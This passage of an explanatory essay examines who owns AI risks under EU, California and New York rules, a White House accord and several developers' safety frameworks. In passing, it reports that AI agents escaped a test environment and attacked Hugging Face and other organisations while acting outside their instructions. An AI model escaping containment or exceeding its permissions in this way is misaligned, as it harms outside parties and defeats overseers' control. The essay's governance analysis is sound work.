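Neither the full framework nor the summary has to name a person for each risk. "The Head of Product owns systemic risks arising from our products" would probably be enough as part of the description, even though it gives only a job title and covers every such risk at once. A company might well keep a more detailed list internally, and the Code requires it to track key decisions in case the AI Office asks for evidence. Outsiders would still have no way to find out who owned the Amharic gap.

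### California: a company has to keep its own promises

California's law is binding but requires less. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most of its duties to large frontier developers. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity. The ninth is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

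Apart from that phrase, the law contains nothing about who should be responsible for what. It doesn't mention owners, executives or a board committee, so it falls below the first step of the scale. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles, including accountability and governance, and found only partial or vague alignment.

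The law could make ownership matter more than this suggests, because it requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If the developer doesn't, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. For example, a company doesn't have to promise that every catastrophic risk will have a named owner who reviews it each month, but once it publishes a framework containing that promise, ignoring it is against the law.

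METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has drafted a template for developers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53, and its part on risk responsibility follows the three measures of Commitment 8. If a developer adopted a similar document as its single framework for both the EU and California, the EU code's voluntary arrangement for risk responsibility would become enforceable in California.

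Unfortunately, the same feature encourages vague promises. A company can easily break a promise of monthly reviews by a named owner, and outsiders can easily check whether it has. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate governance structures", so a cautious lawyer would probably recommend the vaguer wording. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, lists the amount of detail in frameworks among the choices that California still has to make.

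SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". The Amharic gap would probably fall outside this definition if a person used the chat model to write malicious software and then carried out the attack. In that case, a developer could leave the hazard without an owner and still meet its state duties on catastrophic risk.

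#### Protection for the people who manage risk

The whistleblower part of SB 53 comes closer to individual ownership. It protects "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most risk owners for catastrophic risks would qualify, and so would many action owners and reviewers. If covered employees have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, the developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior.

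Large developers must also give these employees a way to report such dangers anonymously within the company. The company must send the person who made the report a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for those accused of wrongdoing in the report.

An engineer who records a dangerous weakness in the hazard log isn't legally entitled to hear about it again, but if the engineer reports it through the anonymous channel, the company has to provide an update every month. The channel is for serious dangers and violations of the law, though, and it would be a poor substitute for routine ownership of risks because it depends on somebody being worried enough to use it.

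### New York: the duty to designate senior personnel disappeared

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 would have been a clear case of the first step, because it required developers to "designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance", according to a summary in the National Law Review.

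The final version of the law omits the duty. Hochul had signed the first version with a memorandum that criticised its broad obligations as lacking "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and had agreed changes with the legislature. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the old article and replaces it with one close to California's, including the same phrase about internal governance practices.

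The first version also required developers to state their compliance requirements specifically enough for others to readily determine whether they had followed them. Losing this requirement may matter more, because it would have made vague promises about governance risky. The final version only requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. "Handles" is slightly stronger than California's "approaches". The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the penalty for later violations is higher than California's.

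The final act does require a large frontier developer to give the names and contact details of a first, second and third point of contact, in a disclosure statement filed with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Under the act, these contacts receive inquiries from the office and other government bodies. The act doesn't require them to have any control over a risk, and the office can't include their details in the list of developers it publishes.

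The rule for keeping this information current is better than most companies' rules for risk owners. A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes, and can face a penalty of $1,000 for each day it fails to correct false information. The developer might have to tell the state if its third point of contact resigned, but nothing in the act would require it to report the resignation of the person in charge of preventing biological weapons misuse.

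The office could partly change this. It decides what else the disclosure statement must contain, and it may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A rule requiring developers to disclose which post is responsible for each type of catastrophic risk might fit within those powers, though a developer could argue that the legislature deliberately removed something similar.

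The act also states that it doesn't prevent a large developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. Removing that right would be unfair to defendants, but keeping it leaves the problem of many hands unsolved, since a developer can blame the company that built the translation tool or the customer who turned off a safeguard.

### The White House accord: monitors and auditors, but no owner

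On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

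It had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them, with SpaceX named in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

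Compared with the EU code, the accord's deadlines cover monitoring (the internal team), assurance (the auditor) and oversight (the board committee), but not ownership. If the monitoring team discovers the Amharic gap in January, it can report the gap, the auditor can confirm it and the board committee can discuss it, but no published deadline makes anyone responsible for closing it. The companies may settle that in their minimum standards for controls. A team also isn't a single accountable official, so even a place on the lowest step of the scale is generous.

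The White House is considering whether to turn the voluntary accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A US Senate bill, introduced by Brian Schatz and Mark Warner on 24 September, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. The bill proposes penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

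### Two voluntary standards

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities for the relevant roles and make sure that people know about them. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations document roles and lines of communication for AI risk, and that executives take responsibility for decisions about it. Both belong on the first step, because a company can follow either one and document who does what without naming an owner for a specific risk such as the Amharic gap.

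No general law obliges AI developers to adopt the ISO standard or the NIST roles, though a company can pay an outside body to certify it against the ISO standard. State laws in California and New York give them a little more force by requiring a large developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards. A developer that commits itself to the NIST roles in its framework would then have to honour that commitment.

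### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). At a press briefing on 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or even recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

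So far, the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mills says the requests went to more than 30 companies on 1 September. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, as the people who drafted the Code's safety chapter had recommended when it was published.

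Further requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after agents broke into outside organisations during the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen as saying that the requests addressed "issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She didn't list responsibility for risk, but "such as" means that the list may be incomplete. Investigators who ask why an agent escaped from a test will probably also want to know whose job it was to prevent that.

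Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. If it doesn't, the Commission may have little power over who owns hazards during testing, when developers find many of them.

*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules from October that would normally give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. By the time the Commission investigates, the head of product who owned a risk at release may have left the company, and a hazard log that shows only the current owner would not identify them. The Code requires signatories to keep technical documents such as evaluation results for at least ten years after a model reaches the market.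 It also requires them to keep track of key decisions but sets no such period for those records, so a company that wants to show who owned a risk in 2026 will have to choose to keep the names of past owners.

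## Whom do frontier AI developers name?

Frontier AI developers' published safety frameworks usually name the executive, committee or council that approves a new model, but not who has to keep a particular risk within its limit afterwards. xAI promises "risk owners" but lists neither the owners nor their risks. None of the six companies below publishes a name or job title for each risk.

| Company and version | Who owns each risk? | Who recommends? | Who decides on release? |
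|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular, though a written recommendation is compulsory | Executive Officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates |
| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Nobody in particular | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates; the board can reverse the decision |
| xAI, June 2026 | "Risk owners", with no titles or areas | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |
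| Anthropic, May 2025 | Nobody in particular; one officer answers for the whole policy | Staff who compile reports on capabilities and safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | Internal councils |
| Meta, February 2025 | Nobody in particular | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team |

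On the earlier scale, xAI is partway to the second step, a role for each risk, because its owners are meant to cover "identified risks". The others are on the first step at best, though they have moved on from the earliest policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of those, and in all three the developers said only that they intended to explore mechanisms such as oversight by boards or third parties.

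### Microsoft: executives approve, but nobody owns

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, tracks five capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, loss of control (a model that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down) and harmful manipulation. Evaluators rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical. If the rating is high or critical, Microsoft adds safeguards and retests, and the rating must fall to low or medium before release.

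The results then go, with a recommendation, to the "Executive Officers" responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or to their delegates. The recommendation must make the case that the safeguards have worked, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk, and that the model can be released in a secure and trustworthy way. The officers make the final decision, so they are the accepting authority.

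Microsoft's rule also requires the executive to assess whether the recommendation came from a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do and to reduce the risks, a duty that most descriptions of the role leave out. QinetiQ supported the Nimrod sign-off without having read the reports. An executive could still do the same under Microsoft's rule, but would at least be answerable for the quality of the testing as well.

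Microsoft's framework sets no minimum rank for a delegate. Under the US military's standard, a program manager can't accept a serious risk, even when senior officials are busy. Under Microsoft's published text, the same delegate could approve a model that was never dangerous and one that was rated critical before safeguards were applied. The company may well have internal rules about this.

Microsoft's framework also doesn't identify who writes the recommendation. This matters because executives who see one model every few months will depend heavily on whoever drafts the case for it, and an author who works on the model wants it approved. The framework does require the internal experts who decide whether to bring in outside evaluators to be independent of the model's development team. It also mentions internal audit and board oversight.

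After release, Microsoft repeats its screening for high-risk capabilities at least every six months, monitors for abuse and investigates serious incidents, but its framework doesn't assign any of these tasks to a specific role. If the misuse filter's score in Amharic fell from 88 to 75 in the third month, someone would presumably notice, but a reader can't tell who would be responsible for funding a repair. Microsoft's strongest promise is to pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate, but the framework doesn't make anyone in particular responsible for calling the pause.

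Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation in the 2026 revision, but it is still researching how to test for them before release and what level of risk to accept. It could appoint an owner for each, but that person's first task would be to get agreement on a risk limit.

### OpenAI: a clear decision-maker and two legal entities

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the most detailed account of who decides. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each covered release, assesses the model's dangerous capabilities and the residual risk, and makes a recommendation. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone they designate, then makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". Leadership must also provide the resources to carry out the framework. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review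 decisions, and the board can reverse them.

So OpenAI keeps the adviser and the accepting authority apart, as the earlier filter example did with its reviewer and release committee. But the adviser isn't very independent, because leadership appoints the group's members and chair to one-year terms and chooses whether to reappoint them. Leadership can also decide without the group, which the framework says is so the group can't "filibuster". As written, the rule would let the chief executive release a model before the group had recommended anything, which goes further than the reasonable aim of stopping a committee from blocking a release by never finishing its review.

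Employees' access to information partly makes up for this. They can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. A chief executive who overrode the group would therefore have to expect that employees could find out.

The framework applies this process to three tracked categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but doesn't assign an owner to any of them. If OpenAI approved a model on condition that the Amharic figure reached 95 by 30 April, the advisory group would have assessed the risk and the chief executive accepted it, but no post in the framework would have the job of monitoring the figure until then.

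#### The document written for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the new laws. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the older framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

Section 6 of the new document, "Allocation of responsibility for risk management", makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's board of directors oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The section refers readers to Appendix B of the *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the process just described, for more detail on how OpenAI governs deployment.

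Regulators need the name of a legal entity so they know which company to write to and fine, and European railways also allow a company to be the party in charge of a hazard. But an OpenAI employee who finds a gap in a filter can't tell from the name "OpenAI Ireland Limited" which person is responsible for it.

The document is more specific about who may propose changes to it. They include the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer and the General Counsel. Any of them might also own a systemic risk, but the document lists them only as people who may propose changes.

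The two texts also cover different risks. The newer one includes harmful manipulation because the EU's code does. The older one has excluded persuasion since 2025, and the assessments in its Appendix B are mainly about the three tracked categories. The advisory group probably considers manipulation anyway, since its recommendations inform the written justification for accepting a model's systemic risks. But OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and relies mostly on monitoring after release. This kind of risk needs an owner more than most do, because a single decision before launch can't resolve it.

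In Europe, the May document is only the public summary of a longer framework, so the AI Office may have read something more precise. In California, it is the framework itself, and the state can hold OpenAI to it. OpenAI's promise there is to "maintain internal governance structures and practices" designed to meet the law and carry out the framework, which is vague and so hard to enforce.

#### Vetoes before training

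OpenAI went much further in September 2026, in guidelines for a different decision, whether to continue training a model. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a "north star" and the guidelines as an early version.

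Under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, as described in 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the training team writes a safety case. A member of another team then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond before the case goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

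The guidelines also come close to assigning real ownership. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the senior leaders in charge of a training run should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should take this into account. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically.

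A head of research could be both the leader who answers for the run and one of the reviewers who can veto it. This is less worrying than it would be with a single approver, because a head of research who badly wants the run can decline to use their own veto but can't take away anyone else's.

The guidelines are oddly strict compared with OpenAI's rules for release. Three or more executives can each stop a training run, while the chief executive alone can approve releasing the finished model to the public. Stricter rules for training are arguably justified now that OpenAI's own models have broken out of a test environment, but the Amharic gap shows that many hazards become serious only on release. The guidelines are also recommendations that OpenAI was still implementing when it published them, and it expects them to change.

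OpenAI's release rules may change too. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its *Preparedness Framework* because its Astra model had come near the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the threshold, and the post's link to the framework still led to the company's page about the 2025 version.

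### xAI: three owners become a general promise

xAI is the most interesting case for ownership, because it has published three versions of the same idea. In its draft of February 2025, xAI intended to designate risk owners who would be responsible for "proactively mitigating Grok's risks" (Grok is its chat model). As an example, it would assign one owner each for weapons of mass destruction, cyber and loss of control. These are very large risks for one person, but the draft at least made it possible to ask who the cyber owner was.

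By August, xAI (2025) described this as a practice rather than an intention: "we integrate the approach of designating risk owners". The owners were now responsible for "identified risks", and the text no longer mentioned the three areas. This could be an improvement if xAI identifies dozens of specific risks and gives each its own owner, but the wording equally allows one executive to own them all.

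The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 keeps the sentence and extends it. Risk owners must now also monitor for critical incidents and imminent threats, and xAI (2026) lists where warnings may come from: red-teaming, automated alerts, comments on the social network X, employees, and reports from users or other companies. This is a better description of a risk owner's job than the earlier ones because it includes noticing failures as well as preventing them. The tester, the engineer and the annoyed user in the Amharic example would all have a way to get their information to an owner.

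However, the sentence was in a section on responsibility for risks in 2025, and it now comes under incident reporting, where a reader could easily take risk owners to be people who respond to emergencies. The separate section on governance mentions no owners or posts. Its two sentences match OpenAI's from a month earlier almost word for word, apart from the names, so readers can't learn much from them about how either company is organised.

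xAI's published limits have gone as well. The August 2025 version had two numerical ones. A model could go out only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which is about as strict as the 95 in 100 in the filter example. It also had to lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. (That second limit was generous.) The 2026 version refers to acceptance criteria and safety margins but gives neither figure. An owner inside xAI may still be working to a precise number, but outsiders can no longer compare the owner's performance with it.

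The company also doesn't identify who accepts a residual risk. It will proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", but it doesn't say by whom.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic has a dedicated post, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, this officer is responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, mainly by ensuring that the company designs and carries out the policy well. The officer oversees resource allocation, handles reports of possible policy breaches, and tells the board about serious breaches. The officer and the chief executive decide together whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Before a release that depends on this judgement, they share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors.

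This officer has a general risk role, like the senior official that the US government's PM-29 control calls for, but with more power. The officer owns the policy as a whole, and there is no published list of who is responsible for biological or cyber risk under the officer. The post also combines two of the four roles, because the person who oversees the safeguards helps decide whether they are sufficient. Sharing that decision with the chief executive doesn't fix this very well, since a chief executive has more commercial reasons than anyone to approve.

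Google DeepMind relies on councils. Under its February 2025 framework, when a model came near a dangerous level of capability, the company submitted its response plan for approval to bodies such as its AGI Safety Council or its Responsibility and Safety Council. A council can combine knowledge of viruses, software and law that no single officer has. Between meetings, though, no member necessarily feels responsible for a particular safeguard, such as an Amharic-language filter.

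Meta's framework, also from February 2025, is the least specific about who makes the final decision. Research and product teams review the residual risk, with help from other specialists as needed. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards, but the framework doesn't identify which leaders are on that team.

### What happens when someone scores the frameworks

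The fullest comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI. It grades the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern the whole process. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations and reasons. The scores are based only on published text and reflect whether a commitment is present, not how good it is.

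Microsoft scored 75% on clearly defined risk owners, Nvidia and Anthropic each scored 50%, and xAI scored 25%. Seven of the other eight companies scored 10% or less.

Microsoft's 75% seems surprising, given that its framework doesn't assign an owner to each risk. The study probably gave credit for making certain executives clearly responsible. That has some value, but those executives own a decision about each model, while someone like the head of misuse safeguards owns a risk from one release to the next. A company can make it clear who decides on each model and still have nobody who owns the risks. This would also explain xAI's lower score, since using the phrase "risk owners" without identifying any is not very informative.

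Scores were lower for having a dedicated executive risk officer, with a median of 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit. The frameworks therefore name the second and third lines, which are supposed to challenge a risk owner, even less often than the owner.

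Governance was also where the companies could most easily improve. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best rival practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance. The median was 20%, the widest such gap in the assessment. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while parts of AI risk analysis still need to be invented. Assigning an owner to a risk is easier than working out how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon.

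Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on categories fixed in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and don't define a process for detecting new threats. If users discovered, a month after release, that a model encourages some people to stop taking their medication, even a company with an owner for each category would have to decide who was responsible for that hazard, and the hazard would have no owner until it did.

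#### How far to trust the scores

The scoring criteria aren't neutral. They follow the framework of Campos and colleagues, and Campos and Papadatos also co-wrote the scoring study. The companies are therefore being marked on how closely they follow SaferAI's own proposal, which includes risk owners. Someone who thought that a good committee works as well as an owner would have chosen different criteria. The study also acknowledges that scoring involves judgement, so the difference between 50% and 75% for a paragraph of corporate prose shouldn't carry much weight, though the gap between 75% and 10% is more informative.

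Several of the texts the study graded are out of date. Microsoft published a revision two months after the study, though its change log covers new capabilities, scope and timing, not ownership. OpenAI has added training guidelines and a document for regulators, xAI has replaced its framework, and Anthropic published a new version of its policy in February 2026. The Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI release documents would not obviously earn a much higher mark for risk owners, although OpenAI's training guidelines might.

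More importantly, a company can divide responsibility for risks among its leaders without publishing that it does. In August 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had leaders for cyber, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement. Neither of its frameworks had mentioned them.

xAI's frameworks have referred to risk owners since February 2025, but this doesn't prove that anyone at xAI has been told they own a risk. Published text is best treated as evidence of what a company is willing to be held to. The low scores are informative about that willingness, because a company with a good internal list of owners could publish their job titles without revealing secrets about its models.

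### Have the posts been stable?

A list of risk owners is useful only if the people on it stay for a while or hand over their duties properly. The people in OpenAI's most senior safety posts have changed often.

In October 2023, OpenAI announced its Preparedness team, led by Aleksander Madry, which studies catastrophic risks from its models. It moved Madry to other research in July 2024. The next head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post during 2025. OpenAI was advertising for a replacement that December and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. The team has therefore had three heads in under two and a half years, with a vacancy before the third, though other staff may have covered the work.

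According to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that senior staff in existing teams reportedly took over the work, with separate owners for biological risk and cyber risk, and that nobody appears to have lost a job.

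OpenAI disputes the main claim of the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the leaders for the three areas all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Both agree that specific senior people lead specific areas, but they disagree about whether the team still exists.

That agreed part is arguably good for ownership. Having a leader for each area, as xAI proposed in its first draft, gives a worried engineer a specific person to go to. But a leader of research on cyber capabilities doesn't automatically own cyber risk, because the research job is to find out what models can do, and owning the risk includes getting other people to fix things.

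Constantin objects that "no single team now holds the whole picture". The Hugging Face attack, for example, spanned several areas of responsibility. It was a cyberattack, so the cyber leader might own the hazard. But OpenAI's own models carried it out, acting outside their instructions, which is a matter of loss of control. They got out through a weakness in a test environment, which seems to be the security staff's responsibility. Under the arrangement OpenAI describes, the head of safety would have to notice such overlaps in addition to their other duties.

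The July reorganisation also reportedly put research and safety under a single executive. If so, disagreements between the two would go to that executive, who has a stake in both, instead of to the chief executive as a dispute between equals. This arrangement would also be hard to reconcile with the separation in the EU code's Commitment 8, unless another executive who runs neither research nor products does the monitoring.

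OpenAI's May document for regulators already looks out of date. It listed a Head of Preparedness and a Head of Safety Systems among the people who could propose changes. The company's August statement mentioned a head of safety and three area leaders, and Constantin notes that OpenAI had not previously named the executive who oversees the work. Some of these titles may describe the same jobs, but an outsider can't tell.

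#### Departures below the top

People who do the underlying work have also left. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). The person who runs such reports has an unusually complete knowledge of which problems are still open at release, so a poor handover could lose more knowledge than a vacancy in a more senior job that involves less of the detail.

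On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" over the handling of sensitive information and denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, the Associated Press (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The three dispute this account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. They write that they acted within the working norms of the time and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly.

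Outsiders can't settle who is right about the dismissals, but the letter contains some facts relevant to ownership. Wang had co-led OpenAI's programme on safety cases, and lost the job less than two weeks after the company published its guidelines for safety cases. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also been involved in it. If any of them had open tasks, somebody else had to take over at very short notice. A hazard log with an action owner for each task would make this much easier, because a manager could search it for the three names the same day.

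The letter also asks for "well-defined internal procedures" for working with outside experts. Risk owners need these as much as researchers do. An owner who isn't sure whether they may discuss a hazard with an outside evaluator will probably keep quiet, so the independent reviewer will learn less about the hazard.

#### Anthropic's officer

Anthropic's main safety post is the Responsible Scaling Officer. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held it first. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took over in October 2024. Anthropic announced the change publicly, naming both officers.

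Co-founders have practical advantages in the role because they are less likely than a hired executive to leave after a year, they know the company's history, and a chief executive would find it awkward to ignore them. But a chief science officer also has a strong interest in the research that creates the risks. Under the EU's code, that would be a reason to make such a person a risk owner and have somebody else monitor them, whereas Anthropic's officer is closer to being the monitor.

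Keeping the same officer also doesn't guarantee continuity among the staff below. Anthropic's published policy would read the same even if the specialist who watches its biological safeguards changed three times in a year. OpenAI has a similar gap, because it sets one-year terms for the Safety Advisory Group but has published no rule on how a departing area leader hands over hazards that are still open.

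## How would ownership work in a safety case and a deployment approval?

The simplest arrangement is to give each hazard one owner in the hazard log, and to cite that entry wherever the hazard weakens the safety case. The deployment approval records who accepted the remaining risk, on what conditions, and what happens if the owner misses a deadline. Developers haven't yet settled on a way to do this. Methods for building frontier safety cases are still new, and Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how the results of a risk analysis should be used in one.

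### Where an owner fits into the argument

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "releasing this chat app won't push the risk of a serious cyberattack above our limit". Nobody can test that directly, so the authors break it into smaller claims that they can support with evidence. For the chat app, these might be:

- The misuse filter stops at least 95 of 100 dangerous requests in every language the app supports.
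- The company suspends people who keep trying before they get much help.
- Thieves can't copy the model and run it without the filter.
- Staff can switch the app off within an hour if the other protections fail.

Each claim rests on evidence, such as test results, and on untested assumptions. One assumption here is that the test requests resemble what a real attacker would write.

Suppose the filter turns out to be weak in Hausa, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers. The company could make somebody the owner of that hazard, responsible for the weakness however the safety case is worded. But a safety case is organised by claims, so the owner may not notice every claim the hazard undermines. The weakness in Hausa undermines the claim about suspensions as well as the claim about the filter, because requests count towards a suspension only if the filter blocks them.

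Another option is to assign an owner to each claim. This suits the people who write the safety case, since every part of the argument has someone to defend it. But an owner can make a claim easier to defend by narrowing its wording, without reducing the hazard. Authors also rewrite their claims for each release, and the owner's duty could end when the old wording is replaced.

British defence projects assign owners to safeguards, so it is clear what each person has to maintain. But a hazard with no safeguard then has no owner, and such hazards probably need an owner most.

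Assigning owners to assumptions is less obvious but useful. Nobody is working on an assumption, so nobody notices when it stops being true, for example because the supplier of a translation tool has updated its model. But a large safety case could rest on hundreds of assumptions, and most of their owners would be owners in name only. It would be more realistic to assign owners only to the few assumptions whose failure would invalidate a major claim, and to set a date for rechecking each one.

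The main owner is best assigned to the hazard, because the hazard exists before any safeguard and stays the same when the wording changes. The people responsible for safeguards and assumptions can then be action owners. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a similar arrangement, where a tracking system connected to the hazard log allocates actions for each unacceptable hazard. It also describes AI developers as fairly well placed to keep such logs because they already publish test results and system cards. That seems a little optimistic, since a log must track hazards for years and a system card only describes them at one moment.

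The paper's larger concern is where safety requirements come from. In other industries, laws and standards give engineers obligations that they can turn into specific requirements. Frontier AI has few such laws and standards, so nothing outside the company determines whether the filter must catch 95% or 90%. An owner who also sets the limit can always choose one they will meet, so someone else, such as the release committee, should set it.

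It isn't clear whether any published frontier safety case names an owner for each hazard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports contain most of what a safety case would: the threats the company considered, evidence about what its models can do, the safeguards, and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The policy doesn't require them to name an owner. Anthropic does promise to keep its safeguards in line with what a report describes, or else to track and report noteworthy departures. A reader could therefore learn that a safeguard had lapsed without learning who was responsible for maintaining it.

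### What goes in the risk register

Campos and colleagues propose a risk register that would fill this gap inside a company. For each risk, it could record:

- the owner
- the risk level before safeguards and after them, for the company's riskiest model
- key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test
- key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work
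- a mapping that shows which level of danger calls for which level of safeguard, and how much risk should remain
- an action plan with timelines, responsibilities and resources.

The mapping, the most distinctive part, consists of if-then rules. In the paper's fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the company must maintain a specified level of security to keep the risk of about $500 million in economic damage under 1% per year.

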